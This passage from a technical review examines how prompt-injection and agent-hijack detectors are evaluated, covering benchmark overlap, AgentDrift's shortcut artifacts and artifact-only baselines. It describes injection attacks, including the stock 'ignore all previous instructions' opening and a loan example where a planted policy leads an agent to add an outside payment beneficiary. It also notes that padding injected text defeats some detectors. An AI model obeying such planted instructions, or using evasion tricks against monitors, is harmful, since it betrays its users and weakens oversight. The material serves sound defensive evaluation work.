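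With nine attacks, it is much harder to tell whether the wording helped at all. Judging by the published percentages, these attacks account for roughly 100 of the 584 outputs. If those outputs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 11 points either way, so wording seen in training could still have raised detection by about 7 points.

The outputs are not independent, though, because many contain the same attack. In the extreme case, PIGuard catches either every copy of an attack or none, and the comparison is effectively between 53 attacks and nine. The interval then widens to about 35 points either way, so it can't rule out a benefit of about 30 points. The true uncertainty lies between this extreme and full independence.

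The nine attacks are not a random sample either, and they could be easier to detect than the other 53. Another possible confound is that *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) provides each attack in a plain version and an "enhanced" version, which adds a fixed opening telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Liu used both. A detector that responded only to the opening would catch the enhanced versions and miss the plain ones, whichever attacks its training data contained. If the two versions were equally common, it would catch about half of each group, which is close to what PIGuard did. Comparing only the plain versions would remove this confound.

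### The form of the input

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form, and that this matters more than having seen the attacks' wording. PIGuard fits this explanation, since it trained on complete BIPIA documents and did best on BIPIA. So does Horizon-Labs, which trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions and scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of Horizon-Labs' training sources and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions.

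Other detectors fit this pattern less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 has no documented training of this kind, yet its larger version caught 69.4%. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble direct prompt injections, which would explain why Prismor, a detector trained on ordinary prompts, does well there and badly on τ-bench. This is plausible, but it allows "form" to mean either the document around an attack or the style of the attack itself, depending on which matches the result.

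The detectors also differ in size, age and maximum input length. Horizon-Labs accepts up to 2,048 tokens, while PIGuard accepts 512. Liu truncated longer inputs, so some attacks may have been cut off before reaching PIGuard. That cannot explain PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo, because Prismor has the same limit and detected 72.2%. A proper test of the explanation would be to train one model on the same attacks in two forms, as short prompts and inside tool outputs.

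### What an audit can miss

Liu's search finds only exact copies of the opening characters, so the overlap it reports is a minimum. It would miss an attack with one early word changed, though a near-duplicate search could find many of these. Paraphrases and new attacks from the same generator are harder to trace. Finding 65 of BIPIA's attacks proves that PIGuard's training data overlap with the benchmark. Horizon-Labs's training data could still contain overlap, even though the audit found none in five of its sources.

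Only these two of the fifteen detectors came with enough public information to audit. For the rest, Liu had to rely on what their developers documented. Wolf Defender's documentation reports an evaluation on attacks taken from AgentDojo, but its training data are private, so outsiders can't check whether training on similar attacks helped it reach 73.8%. Developers who publish their data face criticism that competitors with private data avoid, and a detector with no known overlap between its training data and the benchmark may still have as much as PIGuard.

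When the training data are secret, dates can partly substitute for checking them. The training data of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two judges, end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo appeared, so the model's detection rate of 55.3% can't come from having seen the benchmark. Familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" could still account for part of that rate, because they were in circulation well before the training data end.

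## Agent trajectories: predicting attacks from names and companies

Liu tested detectors on one tool output at a time. Other detectors read an agent's whole trajectory, the record of everything it did during a task. *TrajAD* (2026) divides a trajectory into steps, each with a thought, an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (what the tool returns). In a hijacked trajectory, an injected instruction arrives in an observation and later actions carry it out. A detector that reads the whole trajectory can check whether the agent obeyed the instruction, which a single tool output doesn't show.

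Training such a detector takes many examples of both normal and hijacked trajectories, and real ones are scarce. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), a paper on training data for coding models, describes two ways to produce trajectories. Running an agent in a real environment gives real results, but the setup and tool calls take a lot of resources. Having a language model simulate the environment or write the whole trajectory takes fewer resources, but the model may hallucinate. Simulation is also safer for security data. In *JANUS* (2026), a language model writes the tool outputs, so no real tool carries out the risky actions.

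Simulation can also introduce artifacts, because a model that gets different instructions for attacks and for benign trajectories may use different phrases in each.

### AgentDrift and its worlds

AgentDrift, released in September 2026, contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories with 71,024 steps. Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, generated each trajectory in a single response, including the tool outputs and a label for every step. The tasks cover five domains, each with its own tools: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The dataset has four categories, and its attacks follow three patterns.

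| Category | Trajectories | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent completes an ordinary task |
| Attacked, full hijack | 3,136 | Every step after the injection serves the attacker |
| Attacked, partial hijack | 1,500 | The agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers |
| Attacked, delayed execution | 900 | The agent continues its task and takes one hijacked step later |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads the injection and refuses |
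| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate content resembles an attack |

In one full hijack, the user asks the agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the fees along with an invented policy that tells applicants to send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then adds that address as a payment beneficiary.

A detector needs information about the user to recognize that an address belongs to an outsider. Each trajectory therefore comes with a "world" consisting of a fictional user, an email address, a company, a date and three or four contacts.

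The creators shuffled the trajectories within each category and domain, then put 70% in the training set, 15% in the validation set and 15% in the test set. Under this random split, 1,868 of the 1,881 test trajectories share a world with at least one training trajectory.

That would do little harm if every world occurred in every category, but an accident during generation prevented this. The creators ran 30 jobs, one for each combination of a domain and a row of the table. The first job in each domain was supposed to save a pool of 50 worlds for the others to use. In every domain except email, jobs started before a saved pool existed, so they created their own. These four domains ended up with 271 to 293 worlds each, most of them in only one row of the table. The email jobs started later and shared a pool, so all 47 email worlds occur in every category.

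### Looking up the world

The creators measured the effect with an artifact-only baseline that ignores everything the agent did. It resembles the single-identifier probes for network traffic, but uses a lookup table instead of a decision tree:

1. Take a test trajectory and find all the training trajectories with exactly the same world.
2. Predict the most common category among them.
3. If the world does not occur in training, predict "benign".
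4. Count the answer as "attack" if the predicted category is "attacked", and as "no attack" otherwise.

For example, a medical world has about six training trajectories on average. If all six are partial hijacks, the lookup predicts an attack for any test trajectory with the same user and contacts.

The table compares the lookup's accuracy with that of always answering "no attack", which follows from the number of attacks in each domain.

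| Domain | Always "no attack" | World lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 53.8% | 47.7% |
| Banking | 65.4% | 96.9% |
| Web | 53.8% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| Medical | 53.8% | 98.2% |
| All | 55.8% | 86.1% |

The email result shows that having the same worlds in training and test inflates a score only if the worlds also predict the class, which they hardly do in email.

The lookup did worse on email than always answering "no attack" because of its second step. Attacks make up 46% of email trajectories and benign ones 31%, so "attacked" is usually the most common category in a world, though the other three combined outnumber it. The lookup therefore predicts an attack most of the time and is right slightly less than half the time.

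### Six surface features

The creators fitted another baseline to check whether simple cues could solve the dataset. It is a logistic regression on six features:

- the number of steps
- the number of external recipients, meaning email addresses outside the world's contacts and their companies
- whether there is any external recipient
- whether any tool call contains an external web address
- the number of calls to tools with names that contain words such as "send", "delete" or "transfer"
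- the number of different terms from a list of 26 suspicious ones, such as "audit" and "per policy"

This baseline had an F1 of 0.647. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks, 23.1% of delayed executions and 8.2% of partial hijacks. The AgentDrift paper concludes that keyword and pattern-matching shortcuts can't succeed on its dataset.

The six features are weak, since flagging every trajectory gives an F1 of 0.613. But their weakness is little evidence about shortcuts they can't express. The baseline's accuracy works out at 73.3%, well below the world lookup's 86.1%. Its features record whether an address is external but not whose it is, so they can't identify the world a trajectory comes from.

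It can't detect a recurring address either. Of the 7,036 injected observations, 28.9% contain an address at ext-audit.com, a domain the generator kept reusing. These observations include failed attacks, so a rule that flags the domain would catch between 10% and 37% of the successful attacks.

The baseline also doesn't use observation length or the step at which an injection arrives. Injected observations average 189 characters, compared with 88 for all observations. The injection arrives at the second step in nearly every partial hijack, delayed execution and failed attack, and at the third step in 91% of full hijacks.

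In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found an even simpler cue, the token "2026". It occurs in 74.2% of benign training trajectories and 84.8% of failed attacks, but in only 4.6% of successful attacks and no hard negatives. If the test set has the same rates, a rule that flags every trajectory without "2026" would have an F1 and an AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.647 and 0.734 for the six-feature baseline.

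A logistic regression on weighted word counts had an AUC of 0.999 on their test set, which excluded failed attacks. Its input also includes the injected instructions, so it isn't strictly an artifact-only baseline. Still, a model that ignores word order can almost solve a dataset that its creators thought required reading the sequence of steps.

Observation length is also a strong cue. The injected observation is long, but the other observations in attacked trajectories tend to be short, and Abbasi and colleagues' detectors learned to associate a short average length with an attack. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected observation lowered recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for a logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour, and from 68.2% to zero for a neural network that uses the sequence of tools. An attacker could add this padding, but Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer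 injections would still hijack an agent.

### DriftNet and the task-disjoint split

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), who created AgentDrift, also used it to train a detector in *DriftNet*. They use a fixed embedding model to turn the text of each step into 768 numbers, then add four features about email and web addresses in the tool calls. A small neural network takes all the steps as input, classifies the trajectory as hijacked or not, and labels each step.

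Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a task-disjoint split, which puts all trajectories based on the same task instruction in either training or test. The dataset has only 250 instructions, so a random split puts nearly all of them in both. They also retrained the six-feature baseline on the new split, and its F1 rose from 0.647 to 0.678. None of the six features identifies a task, so there was little reason to expect F1 to fall.

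DriftNet's F1 on the held-out test set was 0.983. The table gives the share of each kind of test trajectory that the two detectors flagged.

| Test trajectories | Six features | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijacks | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijacks | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed executions | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Benign | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Failed attacks | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard negatives | 8.3% | 2.9% |

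The generator combined tasks and worlds freely, so even when the data is split by task, a new task in the test set often comes with a user and company from training. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain repeated the world lookup on this split, it was 86.9% accurate, compared with 55.0% for always answering "no attack". The task instructions that the split kept apart are far less informative about the class than the worlds, because 248 of the 250 instructions occur in all four categories.

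DriftNet's embeddings include names, companies and addresses, so it could have learned to recognise worlds. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge this possibility for the overall verdict but argue that it can't explain the step labels, because a world doesn't determine where an injection arrives.

Outside email, a world in this dataset usually belongs to one row of the category table, so the world identifies the attack pattern. The pattern in turn almost determines the position of the injection. A rule that used only the pattern and always chose its usual position would find the injection in 94.8% of attacks, while DriftNet found it in 98.7%. DriftNet's accurate step labels are therefore weak evidence that it did not use the worlds.

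The email results are better evidence. Email worlds are almost useless for predicting the category, but DriftNet's F1 on email was 0.990, slightly higher than its overall score. DriftNet could evidently classify those trajectories without the worlds, though it could still have relied on other artifacts of the generator, which are also present in email.

### Anonymised names and held-out worlds

AgentDrift proposes two remedies and says that results on the random split without such a control are not evidence of injection detection. It leaves both remedies as future work for DriftNet.

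One remedy is to replace every name, company and address with a placeholder that keeps only its role, such as "user", "contact" or "outside address". In the loan example, the detector's input would still show that the new beneficiary's address is external, but not which bank the user belongs to. This removes the identity information however the data is split.

The other remedy is to split the data by world, so that no test world occurs in training. The lookup then finds no match, so it always predicts "benign" and scores no better than the majority rate. Splitting by world keeps the text natural, but a detector could still use a company name that several worlds share.

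Abbasi and colleagues held out worlds in five different ways, and none of 25 combinations of detector and split showed a fall in AUC distinguishable from zero. They also anonymised names, which changed the AUC of the word-count classifier by at most 0.001. The worlds could predict attacks, but these detectors had enough other cues to work without them.

Those other cues probably come from the generator's instructions. Each row of the category table had its own instructions and worked example, and Abbasi and colleagues found recognisable wording in each category. Removing all digits, including the token "2026", also changed the AUC by at most 0.001, because many other words separate the classes.

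The word-count classifier still had an AUC of at least 0.980 when a whole domain, with all its tools, was held out of training. The same model wrote the data for all five domains from the same kinds of instruction, so its writing patterns remain in the training data whichever domain is held out.

The creators plan to fix the worlds in the next release by giving all categories in a domain the same pool, as happened by accident in the email domain. *ATBench* (2026) constructs safe and unsafe trajectories in pairs. If both trajectories in a pair have the same user and company, those details can't reveal the class. The generator could still phrase attacks differently under either approach, so the creators also want to use several generators and a wider range of addresses and amounts.

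### Testing on recorded agent runs

To see whether detectors trained on AgentDrift work elsewhere, Abbasi and colleagues tested them on 2,686 recorded runs of real language models in AgentDojo. DriftNet's code was not public, so they built their own version of its architecture, and its results may differ from the original's. Their version reads tool names, arguments and observations but not the agent's thoughts. The table gives AUC.

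| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |

The fall to chance means that a score of 0.998 on AgentDrift is no evidence that a detector will recognise hijacked agents elsewhere. It does not show how much of the AgentDrift score came from artifacts, because the tools, tasks, agents and attacks all differ between the two datasets. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift.

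The task itself is feasible. AlignmentCheck is a prompt from Meta for having a language model check whether each action serves the user's goal. Without training on either dataset, it had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before, so this score may be slightly too high.

Recorded runs also contain artifacts, so the high scores in the last column don't prove that the classifiers recognize attacks. Five fixed strings from AgentDojo's attack templates occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the benign ones, so searching for these strings alone gives an AUC of 0.998.

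A lookup of tool names also does well on AgentDojo. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) predicted whether each step was unsafe by looking up its tool's most common label in the training data. F1 was 0.901 when the training data included all domains but 0.495 when the tested domain was held out, compared with 0.448 for flagging every step. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that occurs in another domain, so the lookup usually had no record of the tool when its domain was held out.

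Demirkiran and Ernstberger then tested whether detectors depend on a cue. AgentDojo's attacks appear inside a tag named "INFORMATION", which also occurs in the history of many safe steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model they used as a detector, blocked 74% of safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. Yet when they renamed the tag in 32 safe steps, the blocking rate fell by only 17 percentage points. The same change had no overall effect on GPT-5.6 Luna. The new name described the text as untrusted external content, so the experiment measures sensitivity to the tag's wording, not to the presence of a tag.

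## How a comparison with an artifact-only baseline is built and read

The world lookup for AgentDrift, the probes of single traffic identifiers and the word counts for vulnerable code are all tests of how well a model does without information that the task should require. Researchers in natural language inference made such tests routine in 2018. The clearest examples of misreading the results also come from that field.

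### Answering without half the question

Natural language inference tests whether a program can work out what follows from a sentence. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction), and a hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick might be true or false (neutral). Without the premise, a program should have little basis for choosing among the three labels.

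Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of test examples in the SNLI dataset correctly, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%.

The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. For contradictions, they often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping", which conflict with almost any activity. For entailments, they used general words such as "outdoors", which appeared in the example in their instructions. The worked examples given to AgentDrift's generator probably had a similar effect.

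Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always predicting the most common class on six datasets and matched it on the other four. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that saw both sentences was 80.6%.

### The procedure

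Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four basic steps: choose a part of the input, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model on it, and test the model. A full comparison for a security classifier takes a few more:

1. List the provenance fields and surface features that might differ between the classes, such as source dataset, capture, author, date, length and formatting.
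2. Choose which of them the baseline may see.
3. Fit the baseline on the detector's training set and test it on the detector's test set.
4. Score both with the same metric and the same rule for setting the threshold.
5. Add the score of a rule that ignores the input, such as always predicting the most common class.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related examples.
7. Score the detector separately on the examples that the baseline gets wrong.
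8. Mask or normalise the artifact and test again.

Choosing the baseline's inputs takes the most judgement. If they include part of the attack itself, the baseline may classify correctly using real evidence of the attack, and its score no longer measures artifacts alone. It helps to fit several baselines, for example one on provenance fields and another on formatting, because a single combined score doesn't show which artifacts predict the label.

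The baseline has to use the same split as the detector because an artifact may be usable under one split but not another. The world lookup, for example, works only if the same worlds appear in both the training and test sets. Feature preparation also has to use the training set alone. Arp and colleagues found that researchers commonly calculate word weights over the whole dataset, which lets the test examples influence the features. They also recommend software that automatically searches for a good simple model, which is useful because a poorly fitted baseline can make a detector look better than it is.

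A lenient metric can hide the difference between a baseline and a real attempt at the task. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a language model judge must find the cause of an AI agent's failure. In one of them, Aegis, the judge names the faulty agents in a conversation. A baseline that blamed every agent scored an F1 of 49.2% across all the agents' labels, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the baseline.

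Xu and Gao compute the intervals by resampling groups of records from the same task, because resampling single examples would treat ten versions of one attack as ten independent pieces of evidence. They draw groups at random, with replacement, until they have as many groups as the original test set, then recalculate the difference between detector and baseline. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

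### A worked example

In an invented test set of 1,000 items, an artifact-only baseline is right on 850. The detector is right on 950, divided as follows:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 840 | 110 | 950 |
| Detector wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The detector's overall accuracy is 95%. It is 99% accurate where the proxy feature points to the right answer, but only 73% accurate on the 150 items where the proxy misleads. Xu and Gao call this second figure residual accuracy. They also split the difference between the two overall scores into gains and losses:

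detector's accuracy − baseline's accuracy = G − L

G is the share of all items that only the detector gets right, and L is the share that only the baseline gets right. Here G is 0.11 and L is 0.01, so G − L is 0.10.

Reporting G and L matters most when the two scores are close. On AFTraj, a benchmark for finding the first error in an agent's run, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read only the current turn each got 82 of 163 failures right, but only 36 of these were the same failures. G and L were therefore both 28%, and GPT-4.1 got 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed. The tie also depended on the mix of failures in the test set. The classifier did better on errors that the benchmark's creators inserted (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on errors that agents made on their own (54.5% against 20.0%).

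A detector that followed only the proxy would get none of the 150 items right, so the detector in this example must also use other information. How useful that information is depends on the class. Suppose 100 of the 150 items are attacks without the proxy feature and 50 are benign items with it. If the detector clears all 50 benign items, it catches only 60 of the 100 attacks. An attacker who learns to avoid the proxy will send more attacks without the feature, so the expected recall is closer to 60% than the overall accuracy suggests.

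The 73% figure is also less certain than the overall score. Its 95% interval is about 66% to 80% if the 150 items are independent, but the margin grows to about 22 points either way if they come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together.

Residual accuracy can make a detector look more dependent on the proxy than it is, because the items the baseline gets wrong may be harder. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set this way, and the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, but a hypothesis without an obvious clue could also be harder for someone who has read the premise. Measuring people's accuracy on both parts would help separate the two explanations.

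Wrong labels are also concentrated among the baseline's errors. If 20 of the 1,000 invented test labels were wrong at random, about 17 would fall among the baseline's 150 errors, because a baseline that usually predicts the true class will usually disagree with a false label. A detector that predicted the true class for all 17 would be marked wrong on each of them. Evaluators should therefore check the labels of these 150 samples by hand before attributing a detector's low score on them to a shortcut.

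Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting the examples the baseline gets right can fail to repair a dataset. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new artifact indicating that an example is not a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### Membership inference without the model

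A membership-inference attack is a method for inferring whether a language or image model was trained on a particular item. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted works or benchmarks in a model's training data. To evaluate an attack, researchers need items that were in the training data ("members") and items that were not.

If researchers train the model themselves, they can choose the members at random from a larger pool. For a model that someone else has trained, they usually have to collect the non-members afterwards, which can introduce differences that have nothing to do with training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" baselines, which never query the model. They used three methods:

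- A date rule predicts "member" if all the dates in a text fall before a cut-off.
- A bag-of-words classifier learns from word counts.
- A greedy search picks short sequences of words or characters that are much more common in members, then predicts "member" for any text that contains one.

The table compares the baselines with the best published attacks, all of which did have access to a model.

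| Dataset | Metric | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
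| Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA has the simplest fault, because its members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A rule based only on dates identified 52.3% of the members at a 5% false positive rate.

LAION-MI, which contains captions for web images, shows how an attempt to remove one difference can create another. The non-members' captions were translated into English, and captions were then selected so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. Some original English captions contained stray Russian letters or special spaces, which the translation program hardly ever produced. The greedy search used such rare differences to identify a small group of members with few false alarms.

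The Gutenberg dataset of old books matches members and non-members by year of publication. But the members were added to the online library before February 2019 and the non-members after it, and in the meantime the library had changed the information at the top of each file, such as links that went from ending in ".htm" to ending in ".html". When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the books' text, the baseline's TPR fell from 55.1% to 16.6%.

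That is still far above the 1% expected by chance but slightly below the best published attack. On BookMIA, the baseline's AUC also fell, from 0.914 to 0.803, when no author appeared in both its training and test sets. This put it below the published 0.880. Three of the baseline's other wins are by less than one percentage point. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild the datasets that were not public, so some comparisons use similar rather than identical data.

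The claim that the published attacks perform "worse than chance" goes too far. Most of the blind baselines learned from labelled members and non-members, an advantage that some of the published attacks did not have. Losing to such a baseline doesn't show that an attack extracts nothing from the model. But an attack's score on these datasets isn't evidence that it extracts something, because a baseline can get a similar score without using the model. This holds even where the blind baseline comes second.

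As a remedy, Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger pool. Members and non-members then differ only by chance and by whether the model trained on them. If the developers filtered the training data afterwards, the researchers must apply the same filter to the non-members. A random split is appropriate here because the claim concerns the effect of training on an item rather than performance on a new kind of item.

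### Running the baseline through another model

Some researchers have since made blind baselines part of their method. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) try to determine whether a tabular model trained on a whole dataset. They query the model with altered versions of the dataset, summarise its responses, and train a classifier to separate members from non-members. Their blind baseline repeats the entire procedure on TabPFN-2.5, which did not train on any of the datasets.

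SAP-RPT-1-OSS had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.689 for the blind model. TabDPT had an AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.611 for the blind model. Most of TabDPT's margin above 0.5 was therefore also present in a model that had never trained on the data. Without this comparison, 0.695 might have looked like moderate evidence of membership.

Wahdany and colleagues treat the excess over the blind model as the true signal. This is a sensible rough guide, but the models also differ in that TabPFN-2.5 was trained on synthetic tables and SAP-RPT-1-OSS on real ones. SAP-RPT-1-OSS may respond differently to real tables even when it has not seen them, which would increase the excess if the non-members include synthetic tables. A second copy of SAP-RPT-1-OSS, trained in the same way but without the suspect datasets, would be a closer control, though an expensive one.

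### Line breaks in AI-text benchmarks

Datasets for detecting AI-written text have a similar problem. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts written by people and by language models. Its first baseline was a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as average word length and the rate of each punctuation mark. A second baseline used only four formatting features: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. On three collections of abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, the second baseline had an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997.

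The human-written abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters. The language models returned most abstracts as one continuous block. In two of the three collections, every human-written abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the texts. They replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. This makes the four formatting features useless without changing any words. The table shows the effect on the larger baseline's macro-F1 for five of the ten collections.

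| Collection | AUC, four formatting features | Macro-F1, 27 features | Macro-F1 after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.729 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.746 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.752 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.822 | 0.959 | 0.954 |
| CHEAT, abstracts | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.831 |

It is worth doing both tests because a small drop after masking can mean either that a model never needed the artifact or that it has a substitute. In the peer reviews, formatting alone separated the classes fairly well, yet removing it hardly lowered the score because the other 23 features were enough. Fomin removed 14 shortcut features from a prompt-attack classifier, and its AUC was likewise almost unchanged.

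Normalising the data shows which features the baseline depends on, but not which ones a given detector uses. To test detectors directly, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written texts the line lengths, spacing and punctuation style of human-written ones. As a control, they made the same kind of edit using the formatting of other machine-written texts. Comparing the two edits separates the effect of human formatting from a detector's general sensitivity to edits.

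They tested three public detectors that had not trained on these collections. On the arXiv abstracts, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of one detector's correct "machine" verdicts, beyond those the placebo reversed. (The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27%, which matches the average fall in the detector's score.) The detector had initially caught only 32% to 44% of the machine-written abstracts, so the reversals affected a minority of them. For another detector, RADAR, the average score moved by no more than 0.02, although 5% to 18% of its correct verdicts still flipped. The two detectors therefore depended on the same artifact to very different degrees.

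A further check used a collection with the opposite artifact, where some machine-written texts contain line breaks and no human-written ones do. Applying the machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the first detector's correct classifications, while applying the human formatting reversed only 7.9%. This is the expected result if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author.

### Retraining without the artifact

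Changing only the test data measures how much a trained detector depends on an artifact, while retraining on changed data measures how well a new detector can perform without it. The results can differ greatly, as they did for ET-BERT when Zhao and colleagues randomised its byte numbers and timestamps.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on the original arXiv abstracts. Its macro-F1 was at least 0.995 on the same collections but 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label, on four collections without the formatting artifact. When trained on normalised abstracts instead, it averaged 0.652 on those four, but its scores on the arXiv collections fell by 0.225 on average.

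The benefit was small when averaged over all ten collections. Macro-F1 on other collections rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while macro-F1 on the training collection fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap narrowed mostly because the score on the training collection fell, so the smaller gap is not in itself an improvement.

Another language model, DeBERTa, scored only 0.687 to 0.773 on the arXiv collections. Its software removes line breaks and repeated spaces before the model processes a text, so it could not use the artifact. RoBERTa's lead on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that it is better at recognising machine-written text. RoBERTa also matched or beat the surface baseline on all three arXiv collections, so the claim that the baseline beat every detector on them needs qualifying.

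A strong artifact can also hide the effect of near-duplicates. In the M4 abstracts, about half the texts had a near-duplicate, mainly because the collection stores each human abstract five times. Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split changed RoBERTa's average score across the ten collections by only 0.005. RoBERTa already scored 0.986 under the random split, so copies could barely raise it. DeBERTa, whose input did not preserve the line breaks, fell from 0.740 to 0.687 on the M4 abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute this drop to variation between training runs, but removing the line-break artifact first would give a fairer test of duplication.

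### What a strong baseline proves

A high baseline score proves that the artifacts alone are enough to score well on that test set, but not that the detector uses them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) treats these as separate questions and proposes changing the input to answer the second.

Xu and Gao describe a benchmark whose creators inserted an error into each of 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games. The agent's written reasoning disappeared from the record after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 runs without using what the reasoning said. That leaves only one run on which to measure residual accuracy, which is too few to be useful.

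GPT-4.1, which had no training on the benchmark, found the error in 58.8% of the runs. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels found it in at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after each error, so the point where the reasoning stopped moved to the end of the run while the error stayed in place. GPT-4.1's score fell by about 4 points, and the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99. A classifier with no information about where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so the added text alone explains only a small part of the larger losses.

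The baseline score was the same for all these models, but only the trained ones depended on the cue. Security classifiers usually train on data with the same artifacts as the test set, so a strong baseline is good reason to suspect that they rely on those artifacts, but confirming that requires changing the input.

The baseline's score also does not predict how much a detector's performance will drop on other data. Across the ten text collections, the 27-feature baseline's score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with one public detector's reliance on formatting, but its correlation with the loss in performance on other collections was −0.16. Ten collections are too few for a precise estimate, but a team that needs to know how its detector performs on other data should test it on that data.

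### What a weak baseline leaves open

A low score rules out artifacts only in the features the baseline was given, and only in the combinations it could learn. Feng and colleagues showed this with an extreme example, in which they made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that is also given the premise can read the label directly from it.

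A premise-only baseline would detect that artifact, so they built a second version with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Only the two words together identified the label, so a model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis could be right every time.

The same could happen in security data. For example, one script might save attacks as JSON files and benign items as CSV files, while a second script does the reverse. If the four groups are equally large, neither the file format nor the script predicts the label on its own. A lookup table of both fields would always be right, but a logistic regression on them would score at chance because it adds up their separate effects. Baselines therefore need both the right fields and a model that can learn combinations of them, such as a decision tree.

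Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden artifacts in the real SNLI data. Adding the premise's last noun to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. They regard the extra word as useless to a person, but in one of their examples it is arguably weak evidence. The word "camera" helps the model decide that a boy isn't crying, and people tend to smile at cameras.

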